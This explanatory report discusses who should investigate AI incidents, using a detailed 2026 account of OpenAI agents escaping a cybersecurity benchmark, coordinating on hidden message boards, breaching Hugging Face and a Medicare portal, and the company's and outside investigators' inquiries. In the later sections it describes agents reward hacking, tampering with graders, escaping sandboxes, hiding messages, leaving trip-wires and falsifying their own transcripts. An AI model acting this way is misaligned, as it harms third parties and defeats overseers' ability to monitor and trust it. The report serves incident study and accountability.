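# Who should investigate AI incidents caused by a developer's own models

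## Why it matters who investigates

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or takes a serious action that nobody authorised. Some incidents happen inside the developer, the company that trained the model, while its staff are testing the model or using it for their own work. The developer's conduct is then in question, and the developer also holds most of the evidence. Cybersecurity and transport have long had a similar problem. In those fields, sometimes the company investigates itself, sometimes it brings in outsiders it has chosen, and sometimes a public body with legal powers takes over.

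In a July 2026 case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intruder in its systems. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that the intrusion was the work of an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line). They could not tell which model it was, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents were OpenAI's, and they had broken out of an internal test. The companies made the connection only after OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and tokens among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and the two shared their findings. OpenAI held the information about the task, the agents' reasoning and the state of the safeguards. Three days after OpenAI went public, Fortune (2026) reported that it had still not explained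 how failures in its own controls might have let the attack happen.

There is no settled definition of an AI incident, and the definition used affects which events get investigated. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has actually occurred. The public AI Incident Database also accepts near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. California's SB 53 falls in between, because it covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. Both laws require developers to report quickly, within 2 to 15 days in the EU and normally 15 in California. But the report is the developer's own account, and if a near miss falls outside the legal definition, the developer may be the only one who ever knows about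 it.

### The evidence and who holds it

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the fullest account of what an investigator would need. It sorts causes into three groups. System factors are choices the developer made in building the agent: training data, learning methods, the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and the software around the model. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent came across. Cognitive errors are faults in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term does not imply a human-like mind. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. This incident has three causes, each suggesting a different repair: weak filtering of inputs (a system factor), the malicious page (a contextual factor)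 and the agent's treating the page's text as an order (a cognitive error).

Outsiders rarely learn enough to tell an incident's possible causes apart. In 2025 researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, later called EchoLeak, that let a malicious email with hidden commands make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that the filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request or had recognised them and complied anyway. They also could not judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

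The transcript, the record of one agent's run, is usually the first thing to ask for. A full transcript contains the inputs, the actions and, where the developer keeps it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. The reasoning and the actions can be evidence about all three groups of causes, whereas a user's prompt is evidence only about context. The developer normally has the transcript, and a business that runs the agent in its own product may have part of it. The most obvious way to lose a transcript is deletion. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers terms under which they normally stored nothing. Those terms covered customers' data, and a developer largely decides for itself what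 to keep from its own test runs.

Transcripts that survive can also mislead. Written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, and developers who penalise a model for reasoning about cheating can end up teaching it to hide the cheating. Agents may also interfere with the record directly. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. Transcripts are still useful despite this, but an investigator needs something to check them against.

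Infrastructure logs, the records that networks, servers and login systems keep of what connected to what and with whose credentials, are the natural check. They are the one important kind of evidence that the victim is likely to have as well as the developer. Cloud providers and other firms whose systems the agent passed through are likely to have them too. But these logs can be lost, because the first duty after a break-in is to contain it, which often means wiping machines. OpenAI reimaged the computers it knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the cluster they belonged to. Nothing in its report suggests that evidence was lost, but anyone who investigates after such a clean-up depends on what the responders copied beforehand.

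An investigator can learn from the prompts and the test set-up whether the developer had, in effect, invited the behaviour. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt. Without a record of that change, the same outputs might have looked like a training fault. The developer holds these records, and they are easily lost, for example when someone edits a setting without logging it or closes a browser session without saving its contents. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record the exact model version and the settings that control randomness, so that others can re-create the run.

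Re-creating an incident also requires the model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved and put it in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They could then find out whether the behaviour recurs and whether the model would have gone further. But a prudent developer restricts access to a model that has just attacked another company, as OpenAI did when it moved its copies into restricted storage. The evidence still exists, but outsiders can't use it without the developer's agreement.

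Training data can help show where the tendency came from. METR would like investigators to search the data for similar episodes, and ideally to run experiments that remove some of it and measure the effect on behaviour. Developers guard this evidence most closely, and it is also the hardest to interpret. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the data, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part". A developer that kept no log of changes between versions might not be able to say even that.

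The last source is the staff, who can explain why a safeguard was off, who saw an alert and how they interpreted it. Sidhu and colleagues also list the documents behind such decisions, which cover design changes, risk assumptions, and approval and escalation paths. Memories fade and people change jobs. Employees may also say less once lawyers are involved, and an outsider cannot interview them without the company's permission or a legal order.

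### The case for letting the developer investigate

A developer has a serious claim to investigate incidents caused by its own models. It can start at once, while an outside team would have to negotiate access first. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that they had used to exchange messages. The developer's engineers also know what normal behaviour looks like in their own systems, and documents can't fully convey that knowledge. Ezell and colleagues concede that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse such incidents in depth.

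Privacy is another reason for the developer to investigate. Transcripts can contain users' personal information, and each additional reader could leak it. Giving outside investigators access to a model that can break into companies is also risky. And the developer has a clear interest in finding the cause, since it will keep using models trained in much the same way.

These are good reasons for the developer to take part in any investigation and to investigate first. They are weaker reasons for it to be in charge of the conclusions, because a developer can share its access, or a law can require it to.

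### The conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose judgement others rely on also has a stake that could bias that judgement. Even a scrupulous investigator can have this conflict, and readers cannot easily tell how much it affected the findings. A developer's stake has at least four parts, which affect an investigation at different points.

Legal liability affects what a company writes down about a failure, because a frank account is useful to anyone who wants to sue. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage full reporting. Liability also affects how a company sets up its inquiry. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI worked with outside counsel and with experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security firm CrowdStrike. Such arrangements are common after data breaches, and in the United States they can bring the experts'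 work under legal privilege, which may let the company withhold it from a court.

A developer has legitimate reasons to protect its training methods, and raw chains of thought may give competitors clues to them. OpenAI therefore limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty direct quotations of its agents' reasoning, and they paraphrased other passages. But a fact can be both a commercial secret and embarrassing to the developer, and readers cannot judge a deletion without seeing what was removed.

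Concern for reputation affects how far back an investigation looks, because a series of incidents is harder to dismiss as bad luck than a single one. In a letter to OpenAI, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a staff member's remark, reported by *Time*, that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked for a list of all of them. He also asked whether the company had restricted what the outside investigators could see. These were questions, not findings, but a developer that investigates itself can choose not to ask them.

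The fourth part is personal, and it can arise without any legal or financial pressure. The people best able to explain a test environment are those who built and monitored it, so they end up judging their own work or that of colleagues. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into suspicious activity in a test and advised that there was no need to stop it. One of the more important questions about the incident is whether that advice was reasonable given what they knew, and a colleague is badly placed to answer it.

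### Safety and enforcement investigations

Replacing the developer with an outside investigator does not settle the purpose of the investigation. A safety investigation aims to find causes and prevent a repeat, without assigning legal blame. An enforcement investigation aims to establish whether someone broke the law and to impose penalties. Sidhu and colleagues treat incident analysis as safety work, describing its main goal as preventing future incidents.

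Safety and enforcement investigators can start from the same fact and ask different questions. A safety investigator looking at the advice of 27 June would ask why continuing looked sensible: what the alert displayed, what the staff had learned to regard as normal, and who had authority to stop a run. An enforcement investigator would ask what each person knew, whether the company owed anyone a duty, and whether it had breached that duty. An enforcement investigation can find nobody at fault and leave the cause in place, while a safety investigation can produce a long list of repairs without punishing a negligent company.

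Many systems separate investigations meant to prevent accidents from those meant to assign blame, mainly to encourage candour. An engineer who expects a statement to be used in a prosecution has good reason to say little, and the investigator then loses details needed to prevent the next accident. International rules for civil aviation therefore make prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and restrict other uses of witness statements and cockpit recordings. Separation also avoids delay, because an accused person's rights of defence slow an inquiry down, and a dangerous fault may need fixing within weeks.

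Separation has drawbacks. Two teams may want the same machine at the same moment, victims may feel that an inquiry without blame protects the company, and a safety body that cannot punish depends on others to act on its advice. It is also unclear whether aviation's practice of protecting witnesses so that they talk would work as well for AI. Much of the evidence in an air accident survives whether or not the crew talk, and an independent investigator can take possession of it. In an AI incident the developer also controls the records, so protecting witnesses would achieve little without some power to make the company produce them. Ezell and colleagues want reporting both to reveal causes and to hold developers accountable, but they recognise that fear of liability limits what gets reported, and they do not resolve that tension.

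### Five kinds of investigator

By default, the company conducts a self-investigation, in which it sets the questions, sees everything it has kept and chooses what to publish, with or without hired advisers. In an invited investigation, the company picks outsiders and gives them access on agreed terms. Those terms set the scope, meaning the questions, dates and systems the outsiders may examine, and often include a redaction right, which allows the company to remove non-public information from their report. Invited investigators cannot compel the company to give them anything. They can decline to take part, or say publicly what the company refused them, but they also depend on companies for future invitations. Wijk and colleagues wrote that concern about future invitations had influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

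Governments convene review boards to look back at serious incidents. Members often come from industry as well as public service, which brings expertise but also new conflicts of interest, since a member may work for the company under review or its rival. The usual remedy is for that member to withdraw from the case. Some boards can demand documents, while others rely on cooperation. Accident investigation bodies, such as those that examine plane crashes, are permanent and exist to improve safety. They have professional staff and legal powers to obtain evidence.

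Law enforcers, such as police, prosecutors and regulators, can seek penalties and can issue or obtain subpoenas, which are legally binding orders to hand over documents or testify. They ask questions relevant to the law they enforce, and these may have little to do with why a model behaved as it did. After the Hugging Face attack, several US state attorneys general took an interest. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, nevertheless argued that no government agency had "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew when they wrote, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

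## OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, is the fullest account of the Hugging Face attack and the only one that covers the period from the first warning signs in spring to the clean-up in late July. But OpenAI was reporting on an attack by its own agents. Hugging Face had published its own reconstruction a month earlier. It covers only a few days but relies largely on evidence that OpenAI did not control, so readers can check the two accounts against each other where they overlap.

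### How the attack unfolded

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them in isolated virtual computers, called sandboxes, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could download software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI hosted on its own network. The agents escaped through Artifactory, which could access the internet.

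The trouble started in May, while OpenAI was training new research models. OpenAI found that on 8 May an agent received a task that required files it could not reach on Google Drive. The agent attacked Artifactory to get them and failed, but wrote a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. On 26 May, agents made Artifactory fetch material from the internet.

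OpenAI missed its first clear signal around this time. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access, but training continued. According to the programmer Willison's (2026) reconstruction from a talk by OpenAI staff, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company began training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June that could read messages left by earlier agents. This model appears to have later led the attack.

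By 26 June, agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory. An alert the next day led on-call staff to an ExploitGym run, and they recognised that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. Knowing this, they still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it went down. Responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level takeover. They took the program offline, preserved its storage, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

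By 8 July the agents were online again and had built a second message board, hiding messages in folder names. On 9 July they took over an unprotected application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The following day agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers expose secrets, then ran their own commands on those servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and had copied four private code repositories.

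OpenAI knew none of this when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that agents were now breaking into its own research systems. While investigating that alert, OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion, and had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its evidence. OpenAI therefore found out nine days after the first break-in and a week after the last. It is unclear when the company would have noticed if the agents had left its own systems alone.

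### What each company could establish alone

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the attacker got in, how it moved between clusters and what kinds of credentials it took. By then the company had also checked that nobody had tampered with its public models or software packages, but it could not tell whether the model behind the attack was a commercial one with its restrictions bypassed or one that anybody can download.

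The company hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not yet know who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Reuters reported that the FBI was among those it told. Forlini (2026) could not confirm this or find out when it happened, and the FBI declined to comment (*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

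Much of the detail Hugging Face later provided came from agent logs that its staff happened to recover while fighting the intrusion. The logs were on the Modal application that the agents were using as a base. According to extracts in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), they yielded about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which staff could match against Hugging Face's own records. Staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, including Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the models' safety restrictions blocked much of the work. They then used GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, to decipher most of the commands that the agents had encrypted.

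This was enough to establish that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, and that most of their actions had failed. But Hugging Face could not see what task the agents had received, what they had written to one another inside OpenAI's network or which warnings OpenAI's staff had ignored. OpenAI later contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction, and when Hugging Face published it on 27 July, it could explain the attack as an attempt to cheat in a test.

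OpenAI had all the missing information but did not recognize it for more than a week. Working Hugging Face credentials had been on the message board inside its network since 10 July.

### From the July disclosure to the August report

OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged its models' role in the attack on 21 July, in a post that attributed it to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It then corrected and added to this account several times. A week later, OpenAI said that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also named Artifactory, and said that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack.

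One sentence in the July post gave a misleading impression of what OpenAI's security team had discovered. Directly after describing the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that the team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August report shows that the team had instead discovered the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and that Hugging Face helped it connect the two.

These early accounts satisfied few people. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called the July post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, but asked it for "radical transparency" and for details of the attack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Forlini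 compared OpenAI's seven bullet points of 28 July with Hugging Face's 23 pages, but only the bullet points identified Artifactory, so each company's account lacked details found in the other's.

On 5 August, in a short talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI staff first described the message board and its origins in May. OpenAI's 37-page technical report and a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), followed three weeks later.

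CrowdStrike's task, working with OpenAI's lawyers, was to validate the company's understanding of what the agents had done in OpenAI's network and elsewhere, and to help identify improvements. This probably made technical errors less likely. But OpenAI does not say which findings CrowdStrike checked, what it checked them against or whether it disagreed with any. The report contains no statement from CrowdStrike, so readers have only OpenAI's word that CrowdStrike agreed with it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw the review, but it is also part of the organisation under investigation.

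### Causes and remedies

OpenAI traces the attack partly to habits its models had picked up in training. The most basic is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test, obtained the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded it for this. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that such cheating had become more common as training went on.

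The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents that found the board took on one another's goals. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the board, judged the activity unethical and did not take part.

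OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives only part of the agents' motive for trying to get into Hugging Face. It describes an attempt to find or steal the answers. OpenAI's companion post, published the same day, adds that most agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but thought the automatic grader would also check how they had done it. Many continued to attack Hugging Face for that reason, although OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. The outside investigators, who also published that day, considered the grader the agents' main concern.

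The remaining cause was OpenAI's own set-up. The company had automatic monitors that read models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when given the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. These results are plausible, but they come from tests OpenAI ran after the event, and it had tuned the monitors used in its review to recognise the behaviour seen in the attack. The results also support the reassuring message that OpenAI's commercial products are safer than its experiments.

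To address these causes, OpenAI promised to isolate risky tests more strictly and to monitor the chain of thought wherever its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation. Staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also writing rules about who must be told of a warning and who can stop a run, and is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. Its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. Much of this work was still in progress in August, and OpenAI gave no completion dates for most of it.

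### Omissions and admissions

The most obvious omission is the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published it and did not answer a question about it. ExploitGym comes with standard templates, but developers can rewrite them, so without the actual text outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI's wording encouraged the agents to look for a way round the task.

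Forlini also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's. It contains no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI had shown at Black Hat. The companion post partly makes up for this by quoting the agents' reasoning and messages at length. But OpenAI selected the quotations, and readers cannot see what came before or after them.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI quotes its agents but none of its employees. It does not explain what the team that saw the message board in late May did with the information, or why the on-call staff thought on 27 June that the run could continue. OpenAI writes in the formal report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the companion post that they "should have". The difference may be accidental, but only in the companion post does OpenAI concede that somebody made a mistake.

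Still, the self-investigation is hard to dismiss as a whitewash, because the report contains much that is damaging to OpenAI and that outsiders could hardly have discovered. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had seen the message board twice before the attack, that it had restarted testing two days after finding a takeover of Artifactory, and that its own training had rewarded cheating. It also disclosed that on 19 July agents had gained control of one of its research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, and that some of these agents ran on a model from the same family as Astra, its next major release. OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, so they were unlikely to expose the earlier warnings.

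### The breach at Services Australia

Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI came forward in July. A second incident better tests whether a developer will notify a victim, because only OpenAI seems to have known about it.

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. This account is from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The portal was one of four Australian government systems that an OpenAI model reached that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of press reports and company statements.

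The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI's security team to search billions of earlier runs, and by 12 August the team had documented another breach, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a government system. This counts in favour of self-investigation, since an outsider without access to those runs could not have done the search. But OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the victim. The technical report came out in the middle of that period and does not mention the breach. The report was about a different incident, but its readers would surely have wanted to know about this one too.

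On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses to collect tip-offs about security flaws from the public, so it reported a break-in by its own agent much as a stranger would report a bug. OpenAI explained in the email what the model had done, said there was no evidence of access to patients' records and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent, so the government was responsible for part of the delay.

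According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Any company that investigates itself will be tempted to wait for the whole story before it admits to anything, but the victim needs to hear early so that it can close the security hole and save its own logs before they expire.

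Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in late September and called it "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI apologised within a week in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

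### How far readers can rely on OpenAI's findings

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach recommends distinguishing what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed. The agents' actions at Hugging Face are the best-established part of the story, because Hugging Face had described how its systems were breached and credentials stolen before either company knew they were dealing with the same event, and its records later matched OpenAI's.

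Only OpenAI can describe the failures inside its own network. Its account is credible mainly because it is unflattering, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is complete. OpenAI's statements that it found no evidence of something are even weaker, because they depend on where it looked and how hard. On 28 July, OpenAI stated that it had found no other activity as severe or large-scale as the Hugging Face intrusion. That may still be true, but within about two weeks its staff had found the Medicare breach.

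OpenAI's investigation leaves open whether the employees who saw the early warnings acted reasonably. In August, OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how its staff had detected and responded to those warnings, but it did not specifically promise to publish the result. Outsiders cannot answer this question without those employees' testimony and the messages they sent one another at the time.

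## The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research

Alongside its own inquiry, OpenAI let three outsiders study what the agents had written and done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from the nonprofit METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on AI safety, joined under contract to METR. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. OpenAI admitted the outsiders voluntarily, and the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that no rule required the company to disclose so much.

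### METR's standard and OpenAI's terms

METR had published its own standard for such investigations on 28 July, a week after OpenAI acknowledged the attack. METR was also concerned about incidents other than the one involving Hugging Face. In May it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from several developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or inventing results. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead the investigations of the most serious ones, or at least review them in depth.

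One group of METR's questions covers the agents' misbehaviour, including how they reasoned and whether they deceived people or colluded. The other covers how the misbehaviour arose in training and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledged that full answers might take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could give the public some basic facts sooner.

The day after publishing the standard, METR agreed to a narrow inquiry at OpenAI.

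| Subject | METR's July standard | Terms and access at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The misbehaviour | Models, conditions, safeguards, reasoning, deception and collusion | The same, without the safeguards |
| Wider pattern | Whether similar incidents had happened before | Excluded |
| Worse behaviour | What the agents might have done in other circumstances | Excluded |
| Causes and remedies | Which training reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work | Excluded |
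| Models | Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Records | Complete transcripts or test environments, and searches of the training data | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site, in three visits |

Six of the seven questions in the agreement resembled questions in METR's standard: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

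OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face's records support the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. Almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later, because OpenAI had installed a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July and said that this had erased the earlier messages. The investigators asked for and received one transcript from 26 June, which shows an agent coming across a message board that others were already using. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) noted that the chosen dates left out the warning signs from May.

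These limits kept the investigators from pursuing some promising leads. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many of them took orders from strangers on a message board. The investigators recorded the remark but could not follow it up, because training was out of scope. They also could not examine the on-call staff's advice of 27 June to let a suspicious run continue. Although the date was within the period they covered, their questions did not include OpenAI's handling of warnings. The nine researchers they interviewed told them about the agents and the data.

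The most serious gap in the investigators' access was that they could not use the main model, the "highly persistent" research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack and said its own researchers could not use it either, so the investigators had to infer the reasons for its behavior from what it had already written.

METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000, and used them to analyse the data. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises and could not search its systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset.

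### How more data changed the findings

OpenAI originally invited the three for two days. They started on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries reconstructed from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and then, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were.

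On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a much broader set of records. They also offered to continue with the records they had, provided they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying it would need much more time to assemble the rest, and invited them back for a second visit.

During that visit, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had AI agents search the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the author of only three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the roughly 285 transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity.

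The selection was also skewed, because OpenAI had found those transcripts by searching for traces of the break-in, such as Hugging Face's web addresses and the flaws that the agents had exploited. Such a search would make the incident look like a hacking operation and would tend to miss agents that were doing something else. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI instead handed over all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

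The investigators learned from the larger set that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, that one agent had directed much of the work, and how the attack fitted into a broader effort to cheat on the test. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that they came to understand much of this only on the final day. Their earlier search for deception had missed all the falsified records. Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had started out with "a fundamentally incorrect conception" of the incident.

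If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the public would have received a much poorer account, and perhaps a misleading one. The investigators had no power to demand the missing transcripts, so they stated in each draft how much data was missing, and after the second draft OpenAI collected it. This counts in OpenAI's favour, but the arrangement is fragile because OpenAI could have published with the caveat in place, as it had been willing to do on 3 August.

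### What the agents were trying to do

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, so most never found the board. Those that did were usually persuaded to join the attack. Of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part.

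Each ExploitGym task has a "flag", a piece of data that an agent must retrieve from the target software to prove that it has broken in. Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags. Any of them could then have produced a flag without breaking in and, because of how OpenAI had set up the test, received full marks.

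They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that a second AI model would read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended flaw. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected this grader to notice and fail them. Hundreds of agents therefore tried to make a cheat look honest. Some tried to swap the target software for an easier version that could be exploited in the intended way. Others tried to tamper with the grader or the records it would read. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked.

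One agent, which gave itself a name beginning with PHASEONE (OpenAI redacted the rest), sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. It had taken over from the board's founder, an agent with the same task but less of its computing budget left. PHASEONE recruited other agents to find those near the end of their budgets and persuade them to take risks for the group. A typical experiment was a trip-wire, a small program that an agent left running when it submitted its answer. The program would send details to the message board when the grader opened the file containing the flag, even though the agent that set it up would have shut down by then. Eventually one trip-wire captured the start of the command that ran the grader.

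The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account it had broken into, and asked the board for permission. Another agent, the one that had found the stolen Hugging Face credentials, objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the plan was dropped. In all 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did.

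The report also reveals some of what OpenAI had told its agents to do. The instructions restricted each agent to one specific flaw in the target and warned that it would fail if it used any other route. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's wording encouraged the cheating, though the full text remains unpublished. The benchmark did contribute, a possibility OpenAI had raised in its extra question. The investigators estimate that 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be broken into by the intended route, which gives agents assigned to those targets a strong reason to look for another route.

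### Records that the agents had altered

To run a command, an agent sends it to a separate program, which executes it and returns the output. The transcript records both the command and the output. Agents escaped the containers meant to confine them and reached the part of the virtual computer where this program ran. On 9 July, one of them published a method for inserting invented text before the real output. Two days later, another found how to suppress the real output as well. Within hours, other agents could make a transcript show one command while the computer ran a different one.

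Wijk and colleagues found such falsified entries in 96 transcripts, a little over 7% of the total. The ones they saw were harmless tests. In one, an agent appeared to tell the computer to print "REAL" and then wait, but the reply came back at once and read "SPOOFTEST". The technique left traces, because the setup steps still appeared in the transcript.

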